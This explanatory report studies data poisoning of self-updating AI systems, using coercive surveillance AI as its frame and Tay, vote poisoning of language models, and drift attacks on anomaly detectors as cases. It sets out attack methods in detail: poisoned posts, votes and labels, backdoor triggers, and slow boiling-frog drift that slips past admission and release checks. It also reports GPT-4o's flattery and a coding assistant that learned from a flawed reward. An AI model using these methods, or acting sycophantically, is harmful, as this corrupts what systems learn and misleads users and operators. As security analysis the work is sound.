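# Deliberate poisoning of self-updating AI systems by the people they target

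## How a system that retrains itself can be poisoned by the people it watches

Many AI systems keep learning after release. A spam filter retrains on the mail that arrives, and a shopping site adjusts its recommendations to what customers bought yesterday. Engineers call this continual learning or online learning. They do it because slang changes, fraudsters find new tricks, and a model fitted to last year's data gets steadily worse at judging this year's. But whoever produces the new data gains some influence over the next model.

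Coercive AI is AI that watches, restricts or punishes people who have not agreed to it. Its operator is the body that runs it, such as a police force or a ministry, and its targets are the people it monitors, scores, censors or polices. The people who produce an AI system's data usually want it to work, but this is not so with coercive AI. Some targets, or people acting for them, may deliberately try to degrade or redirect the system. These resisters can poison it by supplying data meant to change what it learns.

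Whether unreviewed retraining makes coercive AI easier to sabotage from outside depends on how the retraining works. Retraining is unreviewed when no person inspects the new data, the labels or the new model before use. A model that never changes after release gives outsiders nothing to poison, but a trick that fools it once will keep fooling it. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that continual learning creates a "moving target" for attackers, but warns that it also lets possibly untrusted sources change how a model behaves. Retraining on fresh data can also remove the effects of earlier poisoning.

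### One retraining cycle

Take an invented police force that runs a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, over public social media posts. About 100,000 posts a week mention the force, and the classifier marks each one "threat" or "harmless". Its week goes like this:

1. The system acts. It scores each new post and sends the high scorers to a queue, where officers decide whether to visit the author.
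2. It records what people do: the text, the account, the time, and whether other users pressed the "report" button.
3. It labels the records. A label is the answer attached to a training example. Here a post gets the label "threat" if several users reported it or if the current model scored it very high. Every other post gets "harmless" by default. The officers' own findings go into case files that the training software never reads.
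4. It retrains. On Sunday night the software fits a new model to the last eight weeks of posts, about 800,000 of them, and discards anything older. Those eight weeks are the training window.
5. It checks the new model against 5,000 old posts whose correct answers the force already knows.
6. It puts the new model to use. If the test score has not fallen by more than a set margin, the new model takes over on Monday and starts to shape the next round of labels.

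Commercial systems already retrain much faster than this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding assistant from users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model, runs automated tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. The rule for choosing which records enter training also affects what the model learns, even without an attacker. The paper reports that Cursor at first discarded records in which the assistant had issued a broken command to one of its tools. Retraining then favoured broken commands on tasks where the assistant was likely to fail, because discarded records could not count against the assistant.

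The monitoring in the invented example also has a close real counterpart. Maxwell (2026) reports in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* that contractors for the US immigration agency ICE are authorized to follow public posts in real time and classify them as positive, neutral or negative toward the agency. She does not describe a model that retrains on those posts. The invented police force therefore combines two practices that exist separately.

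### Where targets can reach the cycle

An attacker can corrupt training by adding new data, altering the stored data, or tampering with the learning algorithm itself. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by which of these they can do. Targets can normally only add data, which they do by writing posts and reporting other people's posts. They cannot open the force's database, change an existing label, or modify the model. Because they take part in steps 1 to 3 of the cycle above but not steps 4 to 6, they can affect the model only through data that looks ordinary.

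*AI Integrity* (2026) calls the data used in continual learning "semi-public" because users generate it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could poison a language model using only prompts and up or down votes. The model, not the user, writes the answers used in training. Even so, when 10% of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, the retrained model made false claims to all users, including claims about an animal that does not exist. The experiments used small open models and simulated honest users' feedback, so they show that the attack is possible but give less evidence of how well it would work against a large commercial service.

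### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning changes what a system learns during training, while evasion causes an error on one occasion when the system is in use, without changing what it has learned. A target evades a classifier by misspelling a word so that tonight's post scores low. A group poisons the classifier by posting a violent-sounding phrase hundreds of times in innocent contexts, so that next week's model scores the phrase as harmless.

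In a self-updating system (one whose model or stored records change automatically as new data arrive), evading the model can also poison it. The misspelled post escapes the queue, nobody reports it, and on Sunday it enters the training set with the label "harmless". The author only wanted to get one post through, but the post also slightly changes the model. Attackers can do the same on purpose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes detectors at industrial plants that operators retrain on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to ignore the real attack later.

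Poisoning by targets differs from hacking because it needs no break-in, and the author of each post may have had every right to publish it. Someone who breaks into the police server and edits the labels has defeated its access controls, and ordinary computer security deals with that.

A useful test for telling poisoning from plain junk is whether the false data change how the system judges the next input. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) gives as an example of data poisoning a line of clothing with patterns that trigger automatic licence-plate readers and so feed them false entries. On the definition used here, that is not poisoning unless somebody trains a model on the entries. The clothing fills a log with plates that do not exist, but the reader still reads real plates as well as before. Stuffing a search index with rubbish is also junk by this test. Junk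 can waste a great deal of an operator's time, but deleting it ends the problem. Once a model has been trained on poisoned posts, deleting them does not repair it; the operator has to retrain without them or go back to an earlier version.

### Three aims

The crudest aim is to make the system useless. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter that also uses a content-moderation classifier as its example, points out that a model which flags nearly everything, nearly nothing, or posts at random is effectively out of service even while it runs. NIST calls this an availability attack. It notes that the simplest method, feeding in wrongly labelled examples, may require them to make up a large percentage of the data, and that operators can usually spot the result in their standard accuracy figures. In the police example, the 5,000-post test would probably stop such a model on Sunday night.

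A narrower aim is to make the system miss chosen people or acts, such as every post calling for a particular banned march. Accuracy figures are much less help here. If 50 posts out of 100,000 change category, the overall score hardly moves, and a test set of old posts may contain none about the march. NIST calls this kind of targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. The same technique can also cause false alarms. *Security and Privacy* describes attackers who get political messages about animal welfare classed as violent, and an operator's friends, or one group of targets with a grudge against another, could do the same.

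The third aim is a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The police classifier might work normally except that it labels any post containing a certain odd string of emoji "harmless". Researchers have planted backdoors in face recognition models, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. Most outsiders would find it hard to get both, but the people a system watches already write the posts it trains on and the posts it later classifies. They often can't control the labels, though, and NIST adds that backdoors planted without that control typically take more poisoned examples.

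### Two kinds of error

Every classifier flags some harmless posts (false positives) and misses some real threats (false negatives). Suppose that 100 of the week's 100,000 posts are real threats. The classifier catches 80, misses 20, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts, which is 999. The officers' queue then holds 1,079 posts, and about one in 13 is a real threat. If poisoning raises the false positive rate to 5%, the queue grows to 5,075 posts, and only about one in 63 is a real threat.

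This mostly creates extra work and a credibility problem for the operator, but it also means that the police may visit some 4,000 more people a week. Maxwell reports that two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, at the polling site where she was working and gave her a written warning over a post. The government later alleged that the post had given an agent's home address, which she denies, and she has reportedly not faced charges. Whether a person or a program picked out her post, the case gives some idea of what can happen to someone after a disputed flag.

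Resisters who try to make the system useless by causing false positives will succeed only if the operator minds false positives. A police force that has to justify to a judge every visit it makes will switch off a classifier that is wrong 62 times in 63. But a force that wants people to feel watched may not care, and then the sabotage increases the harm to the people it was meant to protect.

False negatives, by contrast, hurt the operator, which misses what it built the system to find, and help the targets who escape notice. But in the police example, "threat" covers both real plans to hurt someone and rude remarks about the chief constable, so a system that learns to overlook the remarks may also miss some of the plans. A fair test of any poisoning claim therefore needs both the false positive and false negative rates, because a single accuracy figure can look fine even when one of them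 is far too high.

### Four quantities that decide the matter

NIST generally considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. The exceptions it lists are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and in all three the attackers relied on continuous updating. This fits the idea that self-updating systems are easier to poison. But it is weak evidence about coercive AI, because none of the three systems is coercive and a list of known incidents leaves out failed attempts. Four quantities largely explain why outcomes differ between cases.

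The poisoned share is the fraction of the training data that resisters control. The share needed to do damage varies widely between published studies. *WAPP* (2026) examined a web filter that learns from live traffic what normal input looks like and blocks everything else. On one username field, the filter became "degraded" at 0.2% poisoned traffic and "broken" at 0.5%. With 990 clean records in each condition, those shares amount to roughly two and five malicious requests. The experimenters assumed that these requests had already got through unflagged, which favors the attacker. By contrast, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports an earlier study in which attackers had to poison at least 5% of the human feedback used to train a language model, which that study's authors thought might be impractical.

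The overall share of poisoned posts can also understate the resisters' influence. If 1,000 ordinary posts in the police training set contain a certain phrase and resisters add 2,000 more, they control about 0.25% of the whole set but two thirds of the posts containing that phrase. For large language models, the share may be the wrong measure. Hillel and colleagues cite recent findings that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of malicious examples.

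The length of the training window determines how quickly poison enters and leaves. Suppose resisters write 2,000 of one week's 100,000 posts and then stop. Their posts make up 0.25% of the training data for eight weeks if the window is eight weeks long, or 2% for one week if it is one week long. To reach 2% of the longer window, they would have to keep going for eight weeks. This assumes that each new model is trained from scratch, since a model that builds on its predecessor can carry an old distortion forward. Short windows also undermine some protections. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) observes that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the training data is bad, which suits continual learning poorly. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attackers partly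 by their persistence, based on whether the number of batches they poison keeps growing with time or stops at a fixed count.

How resisters can poison the system also depends on who supplies the labels. In the police example, other users' reports count, so resisters can write a post with one account and report it with another. If only officers' verdicts counted, resisters would have to write posts that officers misjudged. NIST uses the term "clean-label" for poisoning by people who control the examples but not the labels, and considers it a realistic model of many attacks. A system that takes its labels from its own earlier output falls somewhere in between, because anyone who evades it also determines a label it later trains on.

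A system that retrains itself can require new data to pass an admission check before it trains on them, and a retrained model to pass a release check before it replaces the old one. The police force has only a release check, which is weak because old posts reveal little about new slang. *Online AutoML* (2026) cites a survey that found systems learning from live data streams at the edge of a network particularly vulnerable because they have no offline validation step. NCSC advises treating each retrained model as a new model, asking whether anyone at all can provide new data points, keeping the means to roll back, and calling in a person when a tracked measure moves further than it should. Under unreviewed retraining, no one steps in before the new model goes live.

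## Microsoft's Tay and later chatbots that learn from users

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist abuse. Tay is one of the few real incidents that NIST counts as poisoning. The abuse is not in doubt, but there is much less evidence for the usual account that users taught Tay to post it.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

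Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to an IEEE Spectrum article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, engineers trained it on anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, and expected it to learn more language patterns from its conversations. Microsoft's pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

Tay soon had more than 50,000 followers and had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan that people could get Tay to post almost anything. Microsoft spent hours deleting tweets, including a call for genocide, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016).

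Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized on 25 March 2016 in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that the company had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not name the vulnerability or say whether Tay had learned anything from the attackers.

### Repetition or learning

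Much of Tay's worst output came from users who told it to "repeat after me" and then typed a sentence, which Tay posted. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, got a refusal, and switched to "repeat after me". Many of the most glaring examples in the article follow this pattern, which requires no learning, although BuzzFeed News reported that Tay absorbed the abuse as part of its learning.

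It is uncertain how much of Tay's output was repetition, because none of the accounts gives a count. The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer gave the highest estimate in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), where he wrote that he had analyzed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was "almost always" behind the objectionable ones. He gave no figures, and he described the sample he had posted as small and non-random. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole in less than a day* (2016) was more cautious. Its reporter searched Tay's tweets and attributed "many" of the nastiest to copying. Most of the notorious tweets were probably dictated.

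Some of Tay's offensive tweets were answers to questions, not phrases users had told it to repeat. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that when asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay answered "It was made up". The claim that users retrained Tay depends on tweets like these, but they don't establish it, because a model trained on public text before launch could produce either sentence without any help from trolls. Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge noted that within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now". That looks more like a model drawing on text with mixed views than one moving steadily towards the abuse, although a bot that learned from users on both sides might contradict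 itself too.

Users made a sustained effort to teach Tay to support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Tay agreed with one user, but then began sending nearly identical replies that condemned Gamergate. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, argued in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that Tay's "repeat after me" function was left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot that works from scripted rules. He found rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in an old copy of ALICE's script, but only "repeat this" made ALICE echo the user. ALICE answered "repeat after me" with a row of dots in one version and a refusal to play word games in the other. Thomas's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If he was right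 that the function was a fixed rule, dictating to Tay was closer to evasion than to poisoning, because a dictated tweet didn't change Tay's next reply.

Reference works nonetheless classify the incident as poisoning. The *Case Studies Page* of an early catalogue of attacks on machine learning has an entry called "Tay Poisoning", which states that the attack poisoned Tay's training data. Its two sources are Lee's post, which doesn't mention poisoned training data, and an IEEE Spectrum article. A later version of the entry, which appears in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, adds that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and that Tay then repeated the abuse unprompted to innocent users. That would be poisoning by any definition, but the entry gives no logs, retraining date or example of such a conversation.

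A proper test for lasting damage would compare Tay's answers to the same neutral questions before and after the attack, using accounts that had never sent it abuse. The closest thing to such a test came on 30 March, when Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" at itself several times a second. It did not resume its racist tweets. This is weak evidence against lasting damage, because Microsoft had been working on a fix for a week and may have cleaned or reset the model.

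Tay is therefore weak evidence that unreviewed retraining lets outsiders corrupt a model, but much better evidence about attackers and testing. Hostile strangers found a weakness and shared it within hours, with no stronger motive than amusement. Microsoft had run user studies and stress tests, but by Lee's account the aim was to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". People policed by an AI system have far more reason than trolls to look for weaknesses, though they also have more to lose if caught.

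### Why XiaoIce fared better

Lee compared Tay with XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. He wrote that some 40 million people were using it. Wikipedia cites an Ars Technica report of 40 million conversations "apparently without major incident", a much smaller claim. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had never seen anything like the Tay affair with its bots in China and Japan.

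XiaoIce talked to the public for far longer than Tay did without failing in the same way, which suggests that public exposure alone is not enough to ruin a chatbot. But the two bots also differed in almost every other way, including their language, users, platform, legal setting, and possibly software. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, and often told it "I love you". Such users want the bot to work. Tay replied in public, so anyone who made it say something vile could show others a screenshot.

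*TayTweets with Trolls*, an essay on a Harvard site, mentions speculation that America's free speech protections explain the difference between Tay and XiaoIce. If so, fear of punishment might also protect a coercive system from poisoning by the people it watches. But no one has isolated the effect of that factor, and it is unclear from these accounts whether XiaoIce retrained on its conversations. If it didn't, its good record is not evidence about the safety of retraining.

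### Votes that change a shared model

Hillel and colleagues' experiments on user votes include a before-and-after comparison, which is missing for Tay. Their attacker can only vote on what the model writes, much as someone filing a false spam report can only label another person's email, whereas someone who plants poisoned web pages supplies text for the model to read.

The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce the false statement first. In the experiments, the attacker's prompt told the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, and the attacker upvoted the false one. The randomness matters because an upvote makes a response more likely in future. If the model never produced the false sentence, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, the upvote would change little. The ideal rate is about half. The researchers measured a rate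 of 43% on GPT-5, which they used only for this check, and 47% and 68% on two small open models.

They then mixed 200 poisoned records with 1,800 ordinary ones, retrained one of the small models, and asked it about an invented animal without the random-choice instruction. Given two options, the original model picked the false claim 5% of the time, and the retrained model picked it 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the test question to the poisoned prompts. The rate reached 97% when the attacker could write training answers directly. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in all of these cases, so the poisoned model would have passed a release check based on such a test.

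False financial news worked even better, with the model's rate of choosing it rising from 34% to 81%. The rate was still 73% with only 100 poisoned records among 10,000 honest ones, in line with findings the researchers cite that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. This is a problem for an operator who relies on honest users to drown out the attackers. But the experiment stopped at about 10,000 records, so it doesn't show that 100 poisoned records would still matter among the millions a large service may collect.

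The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training records, of which up to 40% were poisoned, it went back to its old answers about the animal and the news. It gave false answers only when the researchers poisoned half of a set of 10,000 records, and then just 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where 200 poisoned records were enough to put a known security flaw into 60% of the model's solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to teach it a new fact. A second training method also gave much lower figures, about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

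The open-ended results matter most for a chatbot, since people use it for open-ended conversation. A classifier that sorts posts into "threat" and "harmless" always makes a forced choice, the format in which the attack worked best. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not test such a classifier. They also used no admission check, and a person who skimmed the 200 poisoned records would probably have noticed how many asked the model to toss a coin.

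### The GPT-4o update

Users' votes can help to shift a widely used commercial model even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal, a score that determines which answers training favours, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Such votes can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

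This was not poisoning, because no one voted in order to change the model. The incident also doesn't show how much the votes contributed, since OpenAI changed the model's memory features and training data in the same update.

OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its staff tested each candidate before release. Some expert testers reported that this update felt "slightly off". But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later said releasing it was "the wrong call". Part of the problem was that the trial, like the training, relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A release check that uses the same kind of signal as the training will tend to approve whatever that signal has produced. An attacker might exploit this by voting in both the trial and the votes used for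 training, although outsiders would find it hard to get into a small trial on purpose.

OpenAI recovered quickly because it had kept the previous version. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's system prompt that night, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. User feedback helped alert it to the problem. The operator of a coercive system can't count on such feedback, because people whom the system wrongly stops flagging have no reason to complain.

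## An intrusion detector that keeps relearning what is normal

For some simpler self-updating systems, it is possible to calculate how much bad data it would take to change their behaviour, though a chatbot is too complicated for this. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) does the calculation for a detector that protects a computer network by learning what ordinary traffic looks like and flagging anything too different. No one labels the detector's training data, and anyone who can send traffic to the network can add to them.

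The detector turns each message into a list of numbers, such as counts of short character sequences, and treats the list as a point in space. It keeps the average of past points, c, and a fixed radius, r. A new point within r of c counts as normal, and a point farther away sets off an alarm. In two dimensions the normal region would be a circle, though real detectors use many more dimensions. Engineers have applied the method to network traffic, wireless sensors and the vibrations of jet engines. An operator could apply the same mathematics to people's journeys or phone calls.

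### How accepted points drag the average

Normal traffic changes with the time of day and with the software people use, so the detector updates its average after every message it accepts. If x is the new point and n is the number of points behind the average, the rule is:

new c = c + (x − c)/n

The average moves 1/n of the way towards the new point. With n = 1,000, a point one radius away moves the average by a thousandth of a radius.

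Suppose an attacker wants to send a malicious message that lies outside the circle. They cannot edit the stored data, but they can send more messages. A message outside the circle sets off an alarm and never enters the average, while one at the centre is accepted but doesn't move the average. The best choice is a message just inside the edge, on the line from the average to the malicious message. The detector accepts it, and the average and the circle both move by r/n in that direction, so the attacker can place the next message slightly farther out. They repeat this until the circle covers the malicious message.

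The detector learns only from points it classifies as normal. But this admission check depends on the same average that the attacker is moving, so each accepted point makes the next one easier to get through. OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because it relied on the same kind of votes as the training.

Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress as a displacement, D, the distance the average has moved towards the malicious message divided by the circle's radius, r. A message that starts two radii beyond the edge of the circle gets through once D reaches 2. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm and the exact current average, which favours the attacker. They reason that someone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the average quite well.

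### Three limits on the displacement

Suppose that the detector keeps all its data, starts with n honest points, and then receives nothing but attack points. The first attack point moves the average by 1/(n+1) of a radius, the second by 1/(n+2), and so on. After i attack points:

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. Each new point has less effect because the detector has more old points to weigh against it.

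Now suppose the detector has a training window of n points and discards an old point whenever it accepts a new one. The divisor stays at n, so every attack point moves the average by 1/n of a radius, and the displacement is simply:

D = i/n

This formula is exact if the discarded point sits at the current average, and it holds on average if the detector discards points at random. Discarding the oldest point, as most real windows do, is no safer. At first it helps the attacker, because it removes legitimate points that were holding the average in place. The attack still progressed linearly when Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector that discards the stored point most similar to the new one, although that rule might be expected to preserve variety. In data with many dimensions, the attack went faster than under the simple rule.

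The third limit applies when honest traffic keeps arriving and the attacker controls only a poisoned share, ν, of the new points. Each attack point still pushes the average forward by 1/n of a radius. Honest points cluster around the original centre, so once the average has moved by D, each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when:

ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, which gives D = ν/(1 − ν)

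After i arrivals, counting both honest and poisoned points, the expected displacement is this ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i. The multiplier approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the attacker cannot push the expected displacement past the ceiling through persistence alone. Luck is little help either, because random variation around the expected value shrinks as the window grows.

The table applies the three formulas to a detector with n = 1,000. The first two distances are the smallest and largest that Kloft and Laskov measured for real attacks.

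| Displacement needed (radii) | Attack points, all data kept | Attack points, fixed window | Poisoned share needed if honest data keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 | 15.2% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 66.7% |

To move the average by two radii, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs about 6,400 points if the detector keeps all its past data, and about 2,000 if it keeps only a window. If the window discards its oldest points first, the same reasoning gives about 1,160. When honest traffic is also arriving, the attacker must supply more than two thirds of the incoming data to expect to move the average that far. With a 70% share, the attack would take about 6,500 new points, about 4,500 of them poisoned.

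The ceiling on how far the attack can eventually go depends on the poisoned share, not on the length of the window. A window ten times as long only makes the attack ten times slower.

### What happens when the detector rejects honest data

The third limit depends on the assumption that the detector always accepts honest points, however far the circle has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and then drop it. As the circle moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags them and leaves them out of the average. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, though their share of the traffic has not changed, so the average moves faster.

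In the extreme case of D = 2, the new circle barely touches the old one, so the detector would reject practically all honest traffic. It would not recover by itself even if the attacker stopped, because it would not learn from the data that could correct it.

All those rejections are false alarms, and they can reveal the attack. In the revised analysis, the operator sets a maximum false-alarm rate, α. If the rate goes above α, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and temporarily switches off learning. The expected displacement can then never exceed:

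(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 15% of the traffic and an operator who stops at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the ceiling is 0.182 radii, barely above the 0.176 from the simpler formula. If the operator tolerates a 50% false-alarm rate, the ceiling rises to 1.35 radii. An attacker might not reach that ceiling, but a police force that doesn't mind wrongly flagging people gives up much of the protection the lower one provides.

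The rule also needs someone to work out which alarms are false. The experiments used a set of requests already known to be harmless, but an operator looking for hidden dissent may have no such set. Attackers who only want the detector to become outdated could also set off false alarms on purpose to keep the learning switched off.

Both versions of the analysis also assume that the average of honest traffic stays the same. This is a serious limitation, since operators retrain these systems because honest behaviour changes. If it shifts in the attacker's direction, the honest points help move the circle that way.

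### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They generated 69 attacks of 20 types with Metasploit, a tool that security testers use to break into systems, and edited them so that everything except the malicious part looked like an ordinary request.

In the first experiment, the attacker had full control of the new data. The detector had a window of 250 requests and used the rule that discards the most similar point. The attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the window to get an attack accepted. Progress was roughly linear, as the theory predicts, but about half as fast as the simple formula gives, perhaps because real web requests can only approximate the ideal attack points.

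To study an attacker with limited control of the traffic, the researchers trained the detector on 1,000 requests and measured how far each type of attack lay beyond the edge of the circle. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 times the circle's radius. According to the formula, the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. The researchers then simulated a full poisoning campaign for one attack on a Microsoft web server, for which the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%. The campaign failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. This closely matches the formula, but the simulation covered only one attack and one site's traffic.

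At these short distances, full memory is only slightly harder to attack than a window. The hardest attack in the table takes 196 points against full memory and 179 against a window. The logarithm makes a big difference only over much longer distances. Full memory protects a detector mainly because n keeps growing. Once the detector has seen a million honest points, the same attack takes about 196,000 points.

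Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5 to 20% of a busy website's traffic would be far too expensive for a criminal attacking it. But the targets of a coercive system may together produce most of its data, so resisters might reach a 15% share by persuading people to take part, without outspending anyone.

### Boiling-frog attacks

Attackers can use the same gradual approach against systems that retrain weekly. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) calls this "boiling frog" poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water if the heat rises slowly enough.

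The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries internet traffic over long distances. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns in which many measurements usually rise and fall together. The detector treats traffic that fits those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much doesn't fit. An attacker who wants to flood a victim with traffic along one route undetected first adds junk traffic to that route, mostly when it is already busy. PCA picks out the patterns that account for the most variation in traffic, so the exaggerated peaks lead the detector to treat large surges on that route as normal.

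The researchers used data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes, which recorded traffic every five minutes. They trained the detector on one week of traffic and simulated floods on all 144 routes in the next week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When the attacker added enough junk to raise average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28%. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary of the work, gave a similar figure of 24% and reported that 4% extra traffic was enough to double the miss rate.

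In the boiling-frog experiments, the attacker added a little more traffic each week. At the end of each week, the detector discarded the data it had flagged and retrained from scratch on the rest. After three weeks, the detector missed half of all floods when traffic grew by 5% a week, and more than 70% when it grew by 15% a week. To make the detector miss half of all floods within one week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%, which would be easier to notice.

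The detector's own filtering did little to stop this. At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5% a week, it rejected only about 5% of the junk. At 15% it rejected much more at first, but after about a month its rejection rate fell to the same level, because it had learned from the junk it let through.

A short training window may not remove the effects of poisoning. The detector kept only one week of data and built each model from scratch, yet the poisoning accumulated. Each week's model filtered the next model's training data, so its errors persisted after the data that caused them was discarded.

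The experiments have two important limits. First, the multi-week traffic was synthetic, with a steady daily and weekly rhythm plus random noise and occasional surges. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but that traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for a detector, so failure there is strong evidence against it. That is reasonable, but the experiments don't show how well a 5% weekly increase would work in more variable real traffic. Second, the attacker needed control over traffic entering the network at a particular node, possibly by taking over a router, which most people under surveillance could not do.

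Kloft and Laskov's rule of stopping when false alarms reach a set rate might not have helped either. It works when poisoning moves a circle of fixed size away from honest data, which raises false alarms. Here, the poisoning made the detector more tolerant, so in the single-week experiments its false-alarm rate fell along with its detection rate as the attacker added junk. At 20% extra traffic, the detector was close to guessing.

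### Attacks on streaming learners in general

Other researchers have studied poisoning of classifiers that learn from labelled examples arriving one at a time. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, analysed classifiers that adjust their weights, w, after each example by taking a small step that reduces their error on it:

new w = w − η × (slope of the error at w)

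The learning rate, η, sets the size of each update. An example's position in the stream matters because an early example affects every later version of the classifier. The researchers worked back through the chain of updates to calculate which examples an attacker should change, and how.

They considered an attacker who cares only about the final classifier and another who wants to damage every version along the way. On streams of 400 examples, including handwritten digits, pictures of shoes, and spam, attacks that exploited the order of the data did more damage than flipping labels. With a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate, the attacker targeting the final classifier did best by changing examples near the end. With a rapidly shrinking rate, both attackers did best by changing examples near the start. The classifier was also most vulnerable with this rate, probably because it depended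 heavily on a few early examples.

These attackers could see the whole stream in advance, which no real attacker can. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) study an attacker who sees only the data so far and the current model, and has to decide how to change each item as it arrives. The attacker's objective penalizes every change and every step at which the model is still far from the one they want. The attacker uses past data to estimate what may come next, plans a series of changes, makes only the first one, and then plans again.

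In a simple test, the victim was learning the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted it to settle on −3 and +3. The total penalty, which the attacker tried to minimise, was 3,643 with no attack and 1,256 when the attacker knew the future data. Planning ahead without that knowledge reduced it to 1,265, but minimising only the immediate penalty reduced it to just 3,372. In seven of the ten tasks with real data, the planning attacker had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead, and in all seven it matched the attacker who knew the future data. An attacker's inability to see future data therefore gives the operator little protection, at least when honest data keep following the same pattern.

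The planning attacker made large changes early and then small ones to keep the model where it had moved it, the opposite of slow poisoning. It did this because Zhang and colleagues penalized large changes but had no filter to reject them. Slow poisoning is useful mainly when a filter would catch anything faster. Their attacker could also alter other people's data in transit and see the model at every step. Targets who can only add their own data would have a harder time.

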